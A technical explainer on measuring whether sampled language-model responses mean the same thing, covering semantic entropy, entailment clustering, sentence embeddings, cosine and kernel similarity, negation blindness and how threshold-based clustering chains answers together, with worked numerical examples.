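# Sentence embeddings and kernels as measures of whether model responses mean the same thing

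## What it means to group responses by meaning

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so it can respond differently each time it is asked the same question. To learn how far they can trust a model, researchers sample ten or so responses to one question and check whether they agree. The model's output on that question is stable if all the responses give the same answer in different words, but if every response gives a different answer, the one a user receives is close to arbitrary. Researchers use similar comparisons to measure how consistent a model is across rewordings of a question, or how varied its writing is. In each case, a person or program first has to decide which responses mean the same thing.

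People can group responses by meaning by reading them, but not for thousands of questions. A fast, automatic substitute is to turn each response into a vector with a sentence encoder, a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and then group nearby vectors. Responses with nearby vectors don't necessarily mean the same thing, so we have to measure how well closeness indicates shared meaning. This requires a clear idea of the right groups, which is harder to define than it seems.

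Take the question "Where is the Louvre?" and suppose that a model returns six answers:

- "Paris."
- "It is in Paris."
- "The Louvre stands in the French capital."
- "It is not in Paris."
- "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris."
- "London."

Most readers would group the first three answers together, although the third requires a little geography. "London" forms its own group. "It is not in Paris" shares nearly all its words with "It is in Paris" but contradicts it, so it cannot join the first group. It does not belong with "London" either, because it leaves open every city except Paris. The answer that mentions the Rue de Rivoli is harder to place. A quiz marker would accept it as "Paris" with some extra detail, but a tourist already in Paris would find it the only useful answer on the list and would hardly agree that it means the same thing as "Paris."

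In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave the year 1998 and two gave the date 1 October 1998. Their grouping step put the year and the date in separate groups, so their method rated the model as uncertain. They count this as an error because the exact day probably did not matter here, but they add that the split would have been correct in some other contexts.

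People agree fairly well when told precisely what to judge. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) showed raters a question, a Wikipedia passage and two answers, and asked whether the second answer would convey at least as much as the first without misleading or superfluous additions. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same item agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. Some of that agreement comes from the wording of the task, since a shorter version of the instruction had caused frequent confusion. The raters also judged a relation that runs only one way, whereas grouping needs one that holds in both directions. For example, "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris" can replace "Paris", but the reverse replacement loses information.

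### Equivalence, similarity and relatedness

Two responses to a question are semantically equivalent when they mean the same thing in the context of that question. Equivalence is binary, while semantic similarity is a matter of degree, so two texts can be very similar without being equivalent.

The standard scale for similarity distinguishes sentences that mean the same thing from sentences that only share a topic. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes a yearly competition in which programs tried to reproduce human ratings from 0 to 5. A 5 means that two sentences are equivalent, as with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 1 means that they only share a topic, as with a woman playing the violin and a young lady listening to the guitar. Relatedness is looser than similarity. For example, "night" and "day" are closely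 related but not particularly similar. "Paris" and "London" are related because both are European capitals, but as answers to where the Louvre is, they can't both be right.

A high cut-off on this scale is not enough to identify equivalent responses, because which details matter depends on the question. A score of 4 means that "some unimportant details differ", and the example pairs "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" with "Two boys are playing a video game". These are equivalent answers if the question was what the boys are doing, but not if it was where they are, since only the first mentions the couch. The scale is applied to pairs of sentences without a question, so raters cannot tell which details are unimportant.

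The meaning of a short answer depends even more on the question. "London" and "Jack London" are equivalent as answers to "Who wrote *The Call of the Wild*?" but not to "Where is the British Museum?" Bulian and colleagues found a similar case in a reading-comprehension dataset, where "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" were equivalent only because the question asked which type of teachers was retiring most.

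The usual remedy is to attach the question to each answer before comparing them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) does this because "London" is ambiguous on its own. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared answers to questions about medical images with and without the question attached. Attaching the question helped with minimal labels such as "yes" or "polyp", but with longer answers, the long shared opening made the vectors more alike than the answers were.

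### Ways to compare two responses

The oldest way to compare responses is to measure lexical overlap, the words they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words found in both texts by the number found in either. "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" share four of five words and score 0.8, while "Paris" and "It is in Paris" share one of four and score 0.25, so the contradiction scores far higher than the paraphrase. ROUGE-L, another common measure, has the same weakness. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Bulian and colleagues give real examples using token F1, a third overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. "NP is not equal to co-NP" and "P is not equal to NP" score 0.84, although they make different claims about complexity classes. "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" score 0, although they describe the same range of lengths.

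An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. Given the question about the Louvre, "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris" entails "Paris". The label should be neutral in the other direction, because a building in Paris need not be on that street. "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" contradict each other. Some entailment models are small networks trained for this task, but a general language model with a suitable prompt can also do it.

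A sentence embedding is a list of numbers of fixed length that an encoder computes from one text by itself. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes the usual recipe: embed every sampled response, scale each vector to length one, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. The cosine of two vectors is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose an encoder gave "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris" the vector (0.6, 0.8), "Paris" the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "In Montmartre, in Paris" the vector (1, 0). All three have length one. The cosine of the first two is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. "Paris" and Montmartre come to 0.8, and the Rue de Rivoli and Montmartre to 0.6. For vectors of length one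 the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so ranking pairs by cosine and ranking them by distance give the same order.

Cosine is one example of a kernel. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a kernel as a symmetric function K such that, for any texts x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the sum of aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. Equivalently, the table of pairwise values has no negative eigenvalue. Cosine meets this condition because, for unit vectors, the sum is the squared length of a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, which cannot be negative. The RBF kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance), is also common, and a larger γ makes similarity fall off faster with distance. With γ = 1, the pair at cosine 0.96 gets exp(−0.08), or 0.92, and the pair at cosine 0.6 gets exp(−0.8), or 0.45.

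Turning these scores into groups that don't overlap requires "means the same as" to be an equivalence relation. Every response must match itself, the order of a pair must not matter, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C (transitivity). In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) use this condition to separate methods with true groups from the rest, and note that embedding similarity is symmetric but continuous. Deciding which responses match therefore requires a threshold, which can break transitivity. With a threshold of 0.75 in the example above, "Paris" matches both the Rue de Rivoli and Montmartre, but those two do not match each other, so either "Paris" belongs to two groups or one group contains two incompatible addresses.

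This failure also means that the table of matches is not a kernel, even though the table of cosines behind it was. If we write 1 for a match and 0 for none, the three answers give a table with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − √2, about −0.41, and a kernel cannot have a negative eigenvalue. In general, a symmetric table of zeros and ones, with ones on the diagonal, has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its matches are transitive.

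### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the method that made this kind of grouping popular, uses entailment models. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024.

1. Sample several responses to the question, keeping the probability that the model assigned to each.
2. Take the responses one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the entailment model finds that each of the two entails the other, given the question, the response joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. This is bidirectional entailment clustering.
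3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group to get a probability p(c) for each meaning c.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), over the groups.

Entropy is zero when one meaning has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the third step with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 with natural logarithms. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, even though the two most likely answers now mean the same thing. Grouping them gives that meaning a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

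Mutual entailment is a strict test that puts "Paris" and the Rue de Rivoli in different groups. For claims taken from longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. An answer can then match a more detailed one, but the test is not transitive, because "Paris" matches both the Rue de Rivoli and Montmartre, which do not match each other. The strict test is transitive in theory, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order in which the responses are processed. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in practice.

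Many commercial models do not reveal probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues simply count, taking the share of responses in each group as its probability. Suppose that ten answers about the Louvre divide into seven for Paris, two for London and one for Lyon. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Mistakes in the grouping change that figure as follows.

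| What the grouping does | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every answer right | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Merges London with Lyon | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| Merges Paris with London | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Splits Paris into two wordings | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Gives every Paris answer its own group | 2, and eight groups of 1 | 2.16 |

Merging different meanings always lowers the entropy, and splitting one meaning always raises it, as Raveendran and colleagues point out. The size of the error depends on how much probability the affected groups hold. Splitting a group that holds a share p of the answers adds p times the entropy of the split, so dividing the Paris group four to three adds 0.7 × 0.68, or 0.48. An encoder that cannot tell cities apart would therefore understate a model's uncertainty, and one that reacts to phrasing would overstate it.

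Even when the grouping is correct, the entropy estimate has some error, because ten samples may miss meanings that the model would produce if asked again. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that counting group sizes underestimates the entropy on average with ten samples, the usual number in the literature. Nikitin and colleagues compute an entropy from a kernel instead, because groups are all or nothing and separate "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house".

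Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by checking whether it is higher on questions the model gets wrong. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong answers have entropies of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives 0. For a similarity score on pairs of texts, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen equivalent pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-equivalent one. Word overlap has an AUROC of 0 on the two Louvre pairs above, because the contradiction had a Jaccard index of 0.8 and the paraphrase 0.25.

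Grouping responses by meaning improves AUROC. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The number of groups alone also predicts fairly well whether the model is right. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings among ten answers when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. This count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

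### What embeddings save

An entailment model has to read responses in pairs, and in both directions, so comparing n responses can take n(n − 1) runs of the model, or 90 runs for ten responses and 9,900 for a hundred. An encoder reads each response once, so it needs ten runs for ten responses and a hundred for a hundred. The resulting embeddings still have to be compared in pairs, but these comparisons are sums of products, which Gautam and colleagues rightly treat as taking little computation compared with a pass through a neural network.

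For small samples, embeddings save less computation than these worst-case figures suggest. The worst case arises only when every response has a different meaning. The clustering procedure compares a new response with one member of each group, so ten answers that arrive as seven for Paris, then two for London, then one for Lyon take 11 comparisons, or 22 runs of the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues add that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and that their entailment model is small next to the model that writes the answers. Embeddings help most when there are many samples or many meanings, or when a method needs a score for every pair, as the kernel entropy of Nikitin and colleagues does.

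Encoding each response separately saves computation, but the comparison can miss differences in meaning. An entailment model processes both texts together, so it can detect that only one contains "not". An encoder has to compute the vector for "It is not in Paris" without access to the text it will be compared with. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot show that being on the Rue de Rivoli entails being in Paris but not the reverse, and it has no separate value for contradiction.

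### How good a grouping has to be

Whether embeddings group responses well enough depends on what the groups are for, and success by one standard does not carry over to another.

A method can judge almost every pair of answers correctly and still group them badly. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so a method that errs on one pair is 98% accurate. But if it groups all answers connected by a chain of matches, as the embedding version in *HEDGE* does, a single false match between a Paris answer and a London answer merges the seven Paris answers with the two London answers. Then 14 pairs are wrong instead of one, and the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.33.

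Someone who wants to know how many different answers a model gives, or which ones, needs the groups to be right. A correct entropy doesn't prove that they are, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If the Lyon answer is swapped with one of the seven Paris answers, the sizes are still 7, 2 and 1 and the entropy is still 0.80, even though Lyon is now grouped with Paris.

A company that wants its system to decline doubtful questions can tolerate a good deal of error in the scores, because it only needs risky questions to score higher than safe ones. Scores that are too low by the same amount on every question preserve that ranking, but errors on particular questions can change it. If the encoder puts "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" in one group, a question on which the model contradicts itself gets the same score as one it answers consistently. A high AUROC for detecting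 wrong answers is indirect evidence that the groups reflect meaning, since it also depends on how often the model's answers vary in meaning when it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. In that case a perfect grouping gives an entropy of zero, and the test counts it as a miss.

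## How sentence encoders place texts and what cosine reads

Most sentence encoders are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one. These vectors depend on context, so "Paris" gets a different vector in "It is in Paris" than in "Paris, Texas". The encoder then turns the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. It either averages them or keeps only the vector of a special marker token at the start or end of the text.

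Averaging word vectors can make small edits hard to detect. Suppose, for simplicity, that every word had a fixed vector of length one, at right angles to the vectors of all other words. "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" share four words, so their averages would have a cosine of 4/(√4 × √5), or 0.89. "It is in Paris" and "Paris" share one word, so their cosine would be only 1/√4, or 0.5. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would have a cosine of exactly 1, because averaging ignores word order.

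In a real encoder, each token's vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so the two sentences about the dog get different vectors. How different they are depends on how the encoder was trained.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training adjusts an encoder so that labeled pairs of texts end up close together and other pairs end up far apart. Each example has an anchor text, a positive that should be close to it, and one or more negatives that should not. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common loss function:

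−log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ).

Here s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, and each s⁻ is its similarity to a negative. The similarity s is often the cosine divided by a small constant called the temperature. Training reduces the loss by raising s⁺ and lowering each s⁻.

In the basic version of this method, the negatives are the positives of other, randomly chosen anchors, so they are usually about something else. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor, and a random negative has a cosine of 0.3. The loss is ln(1 + exp(3 − 8)), or 0.007, so training on this example barely changes the encoder. If the negative were the anchor's own negation, with a cosine of 0.95, the loss would be ln(1 + exp(9.5 − 8)), or 1.70. Training would then push the two apart, but only if the data included that pair. Researchers call such deliberately difficult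 examples hard negatives.

The positive training pairs also tend to share a topic rather than a claim. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, lists typical sources, such as titles paired with the texts below them and search queries paired with documents. A query and a document that answers it are about the same thing but do not say the same thing. Moghadasi also argues that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" are close to ideal positives, so training actively compresses the difference between them. Training would do that only if the data labeled such pairs as matches. A shortage of hard negatives of this kind would be enough to explain the similarity, since little in training would then separate the two reviews.

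### What similarity benchmarks reward

Developers often test encoders against human similarity ratings on the 0-to-5 scale described above. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) points out that the scale mainly covers topic and shared details and has no rule for negation. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are about the same subject and detail but contradict each other.

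Cao negated sentences from a standard benchmark built on this scale to see where encoders place such pairs. On average, the encoders placed a sentence about as close to its negation as to a sentence whose similarity to it people had rated between 3 and 4 (roughly equivalent, with some important differences).

An encoder's score on this benchmark is the correlation between its cosines and the human ratings. A high score shows that the encoder orders pairs well from unrelated to equivalent, but it is a poor guide to the cosine values themselves. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 1, most of Cao's encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. So a threshold of 0.75 would reject nearly all unrelated pairs with one encoder and could accept many of them with another.

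The benchmark gives developers little reason to make encoders better at separating sentences from their negations. When Cao reweighted the vector coordinates of eight encoders to improve this separation, the encoders' average correlation with the human ratings fell by about one point.

### Can one vector separate small edits from paraphrases?

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that the problem does not come only from the training data. They consider edits that change a sentence's meaning but few of its words: adding a negation, swapping who did what to whom, or moving an attribute from one object to another. They claim that the cosine of two pooled vectors cannot reliably separate all such edits from paraphrases.

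The argument relies on *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space.

1. The vector for two objects should be close to the vector of each object and far from everything else. The best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one.
2. An attribute shifts an object's vector slightly toward the attribute's own vector. "A red car and a black ball" then becomes a weighted sum of car, ball, red and black. "A black car and a red ball" gives the same sum, so the two have the same vector.
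3. A text should be further from its negation than from any other text. Together with the other conditions, this forces a text and its negation to point in opposite directions. But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" would be exactly as similar as "cat" and "dog". Kang and colleagues say they should be more similar, because both are true of almost everything.

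Ralev and colleagues apply this reasoning to text alone. They state an informal theorem that if an encoder keeps texts close to their parts, a fixed cosine margin cannot separate some small edits from paraphrases. They refer to Kang and colleagues for the full proofs.

Separation may still be possible. Step 1 uses the best possible vector, but an encoder only needs one that is close enough. Let the first coordinate stand for what the two sentences about the dog have in common, and give them the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Each has a cosine of 0.8 with the shared content, but their cosine with each other is 0.64. Paraphrases of either sentence could have the same vector as the original, so a threshold of 0.9 would group them with it and keep the two sentences apart. The condition on negation is also stricter than grouping requires. "It is not in Paris" only has to be further from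 "It is in Paris" than the paraphrases are, and doesn't have to point away from it.

The example does show that separating the two sentences takes up part of each vector, which leaves less of it for the topic. We would need experiments to measure how large this effect is in practice.

### The cost of training on small edits

Ralev and colleagues trained two versions of each of four encoders. One version learned from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and relevant passages. The other learned from the same kind of data plus slightly edited texts as hard negatives, which made up 19% of its examples. They tested both on NanoBEIR, a collection of search tasks not used in training. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

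| Encoder | Standard training | With small edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The cosine between a sentence and its edited version fell clearly for negations and reversed spatial relations, but less clearly for swapped roles and attributes.

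The training recipe may account for part of the loss. In the added examples, the positive was the anchor sentence itself, so these examples trained the encoders to push near-copies away but not to keep rewordings close. Using real paraphrases as positives might have made the loss smaller. Each run also took only about four minutes, and a more careful setup might have kept the fourth encoder from collapsing.

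Truong and colleagues trained their encoder differently and also found a trade-off. Their positives were hedged versions of the anchor, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school", and their negatives were negations. Their encoder's average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2, but its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Its average across all 56 general datasets fell by less than two points. Another encoder in their comparison, from the company Jina, was also trained on negations. It scored 44.8 on retrieval but averaged only 36.1 on the negation benchmarks, so it doesn't show that an encoder can do well at both.

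One way to avoid the trade-off is to compare the token vectors directly instead of pooling them. Ralev and colleagues computed the cosine between every token in one text and every token in the other, then trained a small transformer on the table of cosines. The transformer distinguished slightly edited texts from the originals much better than the pooled cosine did. A simpler method, which averages the best match for each token, improved search results but still rated the edited texts as almost identical to the originals.

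### Is cosine the right measure?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in some recommendation models. These models learn a vector for each user and each film, and predict the user's interest in the film from the dot product of the two.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the dot products between users and films stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two films now have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would give a cosine of −0.8.

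The cosines are arbitrary only when the model learns from dot products rather than cosines and the penalty that keeps its numbers small depends only on the product of the user and film vectors. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, rescaling them changes the penalty, so the cosines are no longer arbitrary. Steck and colleagues prove this for linear models. They expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

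Sentence encoders trained on cosine avoid this problem, as Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, because stretching one coordinate changes a loss that depends on the cosine. Scaling vectors to length one after training on dot products does not help, because the vectors already contain the arbitrary stretching. The proof shows that the cosines of encoders trained on cosine are not arbitrary, but it doesn't establish Bouhsine's further claim that they reflect real semantic relationships. What they measure still depends on the training pairs.

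In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested whether the closeness of two embeddings predicts how similar their information is. They used BERT and three related transformers to represent each sentence in several ways, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of the special marker token. They trained simple classifiers on each representation for 216 linguistic tasks. In Electra, the average and the marker vector were almost at right angles, but classifiers trained on them did about equally well. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but the classifiers performed very differently.

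This is weak evidence against grouping responses by cosine. Nastase and Merlo deliberately left out encoders trained for similarity, the kind people use for grouping. They also compared different kinds of vectors for the same sentence, whereas grouping compares the same kind of vector across different sentences. Applying the same 90-degree rotation to every marker vector could put each one at right angles to its sentence's average vector without changing the cosine between any two marker vectors.

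### Information that cosine barely reflects

The experiments by Nastase and Merlo show that a classifier can find information that cosine misses. A classifier learns a separate weight for each coordinate, while cosine weights them all equally. An embedding can therefore contain a distinction that barely affects its cosine with other embeddings.

Moghadasi measured this gap for sentiment, using eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026. On one set of film reviews, a linear classifier told positive sentences from negative ones with 77% to 91% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Yet the average cosine between sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.005 to 0.064 higher than between sentences with opposite sentiments.

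The reason is that sentiment makes up a small part of each vector. In the four encoders for which Moghadasi gives figures, the direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance. If unit vectors have a sentiment coordinate of 0.2 or −0.2, that coordinate raises the cosine by 0.04 when two sentences share a sentiment and lowers it by 0.04 when their sentiments are opposite. A difference in subject can easily change the cosine by more than that.

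Small gaps in cosine are not conclusive by themselves, because some encoders place all texts close together. Even the topic of a news article changed cosine by only 0.02 to 0.08. A better test is whether the nearest sentences share the same sentiment. The most accurate sentiment classifier used vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B and reached 91.3%, but ranking sentences by the cosine of those vectors gave an average precision of only 64.3%, compared with about 50% for a random order. A small network trained to transform the same vectors raised average precision to 90.3%. In three other encoders, however, this transformation cut the correlation with human similarity ratings by 38 to 41 points.

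Negation follows a similar pattern. Cao gave more weight to coordinates that made a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. With weights learned from 200 examples, eight encoders' average accuracy at picking the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combined negations and antonyms rose from 59% to 74%. The encoders themselves had not changed, so their vectors must already have contained some of the information that the unweighted comparison missed. Ordinary cosine also reflects part of this information. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) matched pairs for shared wording and found that, in 29 of 36 comparisons, reversing the meaning moved the vectors more than restating it.

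In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in CLIP. Adding "not" shifted the text vectors in a fairly consistent direction, but searches for an object and for "no" such object ranked images in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94). They then amplified the part of each vector that the object names did not explain. For negated searches, the AUROC for ranking images without the object above images with it rose from 0.12 to about 0.66. Amplification did not help with "neither A nor B" because that part of the vector pointed the wrong way.

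A successful classifier can also make an embedding look more informative than it is. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on vectors from inside CLIP's text encoder distinguished captions from their negations with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier could do this by detecting only the negation word, while grouping answers by meaning also requires knowing what the word applies to.

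Some information may be hard to recover from the embeddings. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether embeddings from MiniLM and Qwen3 show which propositions a sentence contains. The cosine between a sentence and a proposition was 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the sentence contained the proposition. After whitening, which evens out the vectors' spread across directions, the correlation with an entailment model's scores was only about 0.30. The same problem would arise in checking whether "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris" includes the answer "Paris".

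### The effect of adding the question

Attaching the question to each answer gives the encoder context, but the shared opening also makes the vectors more alike. In the simplified model with one fixed vector per word, for example, "Paris" and "London" have a cosine of 0 on their own. With "Where is the Louvre?" in front of both, they share four of their five words, and the cosine rises to 0.8. For "Paris" and "It is in Paris", it rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The gap between the wrong match and the right one shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, and a threshold chosen for bare answers would put London and Paris in the same group.

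A longer question can even reverse the order. With a ten-word question that shares no words with the answers, "Paris" and "London" have a cosine of 0.91, while "Paris" and "It is in Paris" have a cosine of 0.89, because the longer answer adds three extra words. Real encoders take context into account and don't necessarily behave this way. Still, the model may explain why Gautam and colleagues found that adding the question helped with minimal labels but not with longer answers. Adding the same question to labels of equal length doesn't change the order of their similarities, and context can help these labels most.

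Some newer encoders also accept an instruction that describes the task. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) lists Qwen3-Embedding's instruction for similarity benchmarks as "Retrieve semantically similar text", which specifies similarity rather than equivalence. Telling an encoder what the vectors are for can help. When Moghadasi switched the encoder Jina-v5-small from its retrieval mode to its classification mode, the average precision for sentiment rose from 63.2% to 73.8%, about half the improvement from training a small network on the retrieval vectors.

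### Newer and larger encoders

Many recent encoders start from a large language model instead of a smaller network such as BERT. Developers then adapt the model to produce embeddings, usually with contrastive training. According to Cao, most of these encoders have about 7 billion parameters and produce vectors with around 4,000 coordinates, compared with about 1,000 for encoders based on BERT.

Larger encoders do not reliably solve the problem with negation. Cao tested three encoders built on language models on the same three-way paraphrase task. The best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, but the other two reached 55% and 59%, no better than the average of the smaller encoders. Reweighting the coordinates improved all three, so their cosines also left out information that the vectors contained.

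Moghadasi tested encoders as recent as 2025 and 2026, including Qwen3-Embedding, Microsoft's Harrier-OSS-v1 and Jina-v5. The sentiment gap in cosine did not grow with newer or larger models, although the classifiers became more accurate. Moghadasi did not test the leading encoders with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Ralev and colleagues used only much smaller encoders to measure how much training on small edits reduces retrieval performance, and the encoder with the best initial retrieval score lost the most.

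## From pairwise similarity to groups and entropy scores

Comparing ten answers in pairs gives 45 cosines. To estimate a model's uncertainty, a program has to reduce these numbers to a set of groups or a single score. This step can add errors, and it usually uses no information about what the answers mean beyond the cosines.

### Why near matches form chains

Matches based on a cosine threshold are not transitive, as the two Paris addresses showed. If A and B have a cosine of 0.90, and so do B and C, each pair is about 26 degrees apart. A and C are farthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of B in the same plane. The angle between them is then about 52 degrees, and their cosine is only 0.62.

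That is the lowest possible value, because the angle between A and C cannot exceed the sum of the other two angles. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) restates this rule in terms of cosines. If the two known cosines are a and b, the third is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which here is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) uses the same bound to skip unnecessary comparisons when clustering large collections.

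In a space with hundreds of dimensions, A and C will rarely lie on exactly opposite sides of B. If they differ from B in directions at right angles to each other, the cosine between A and C is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is still below the threshold. In the worst case, the cosine between the two ends of a chain falls to 0.22 after three matches and −0.23 after four.

A stricter threshold helps, but it would have to be about 0.975 to guarantee that two answers that both match a third have a cosine of at least 0.90 with each other. Many paraphrases would fail to match at that threshold.

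### How clustering algorithms treat a chain

Clustering algorithms group the chain A, B, C differently when the threshold is 0.90. Grouping by connected components puts all three answers together because a path of matches links them, so the entropy is zero even though A and C do not match. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to match, so it separates A and C and must put B with one of them. There is no basis in the cosines for choosing which. Either way, one group has two answers and the other has one, so the entropy is 0.64.

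The procedure used for semantic entropy compares each new answer with the first member of every group, so it can give either result. If B comes first, A and C both join its group. If A comes first, B joins A, and C starts its own group. The same three answers therefore have an entropy of 0 or 0.64, depending on the order in which the model produced them.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every answer in its own group and merges nearby groups until the remaining groups are too far apart. The cut-off distance depends on how densely the embeddings are packed. This accounts for encoders that place all texts close together, but density is not a reliable sign of agreement, because ten rewordings of one answer can be as tightly packed as ten different answers in the same sentence pattern. The method also scores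 each answer's similarity to the center of every group, so B can partly support two groups.

DBSCAN, a widely used algorithm, is meant to prevent chains by requiring dense neighborhoods. Its two settings are a radius and a minimum number of neighbors. An answer is a core point if at least the minimum number of answers, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other share a group, and any other answer within the radius of a core point joins that point's group. DBSCAN labels the rest as noise.

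Answer B in the chain A, B, C has three answers in its neighborhood, and A and C have two each. All three answers form one group if the minimum neighborhood size is two or three, and all three are noise if it is four.

The density requirement keeps two spread-out groups separate when a single stray answer lies between them and is close to only one member of each. But short answers often repeat word for word, and identical texts have identical vectors. Suppose four answers read "Paris", four read "London" and one reads "Paris or London". If the last answer matches both "Paris" and "London", it matches all eight copies and is a core point whenever the minimum is nine or lower. DBSCAN then puts all nine answers in one group.

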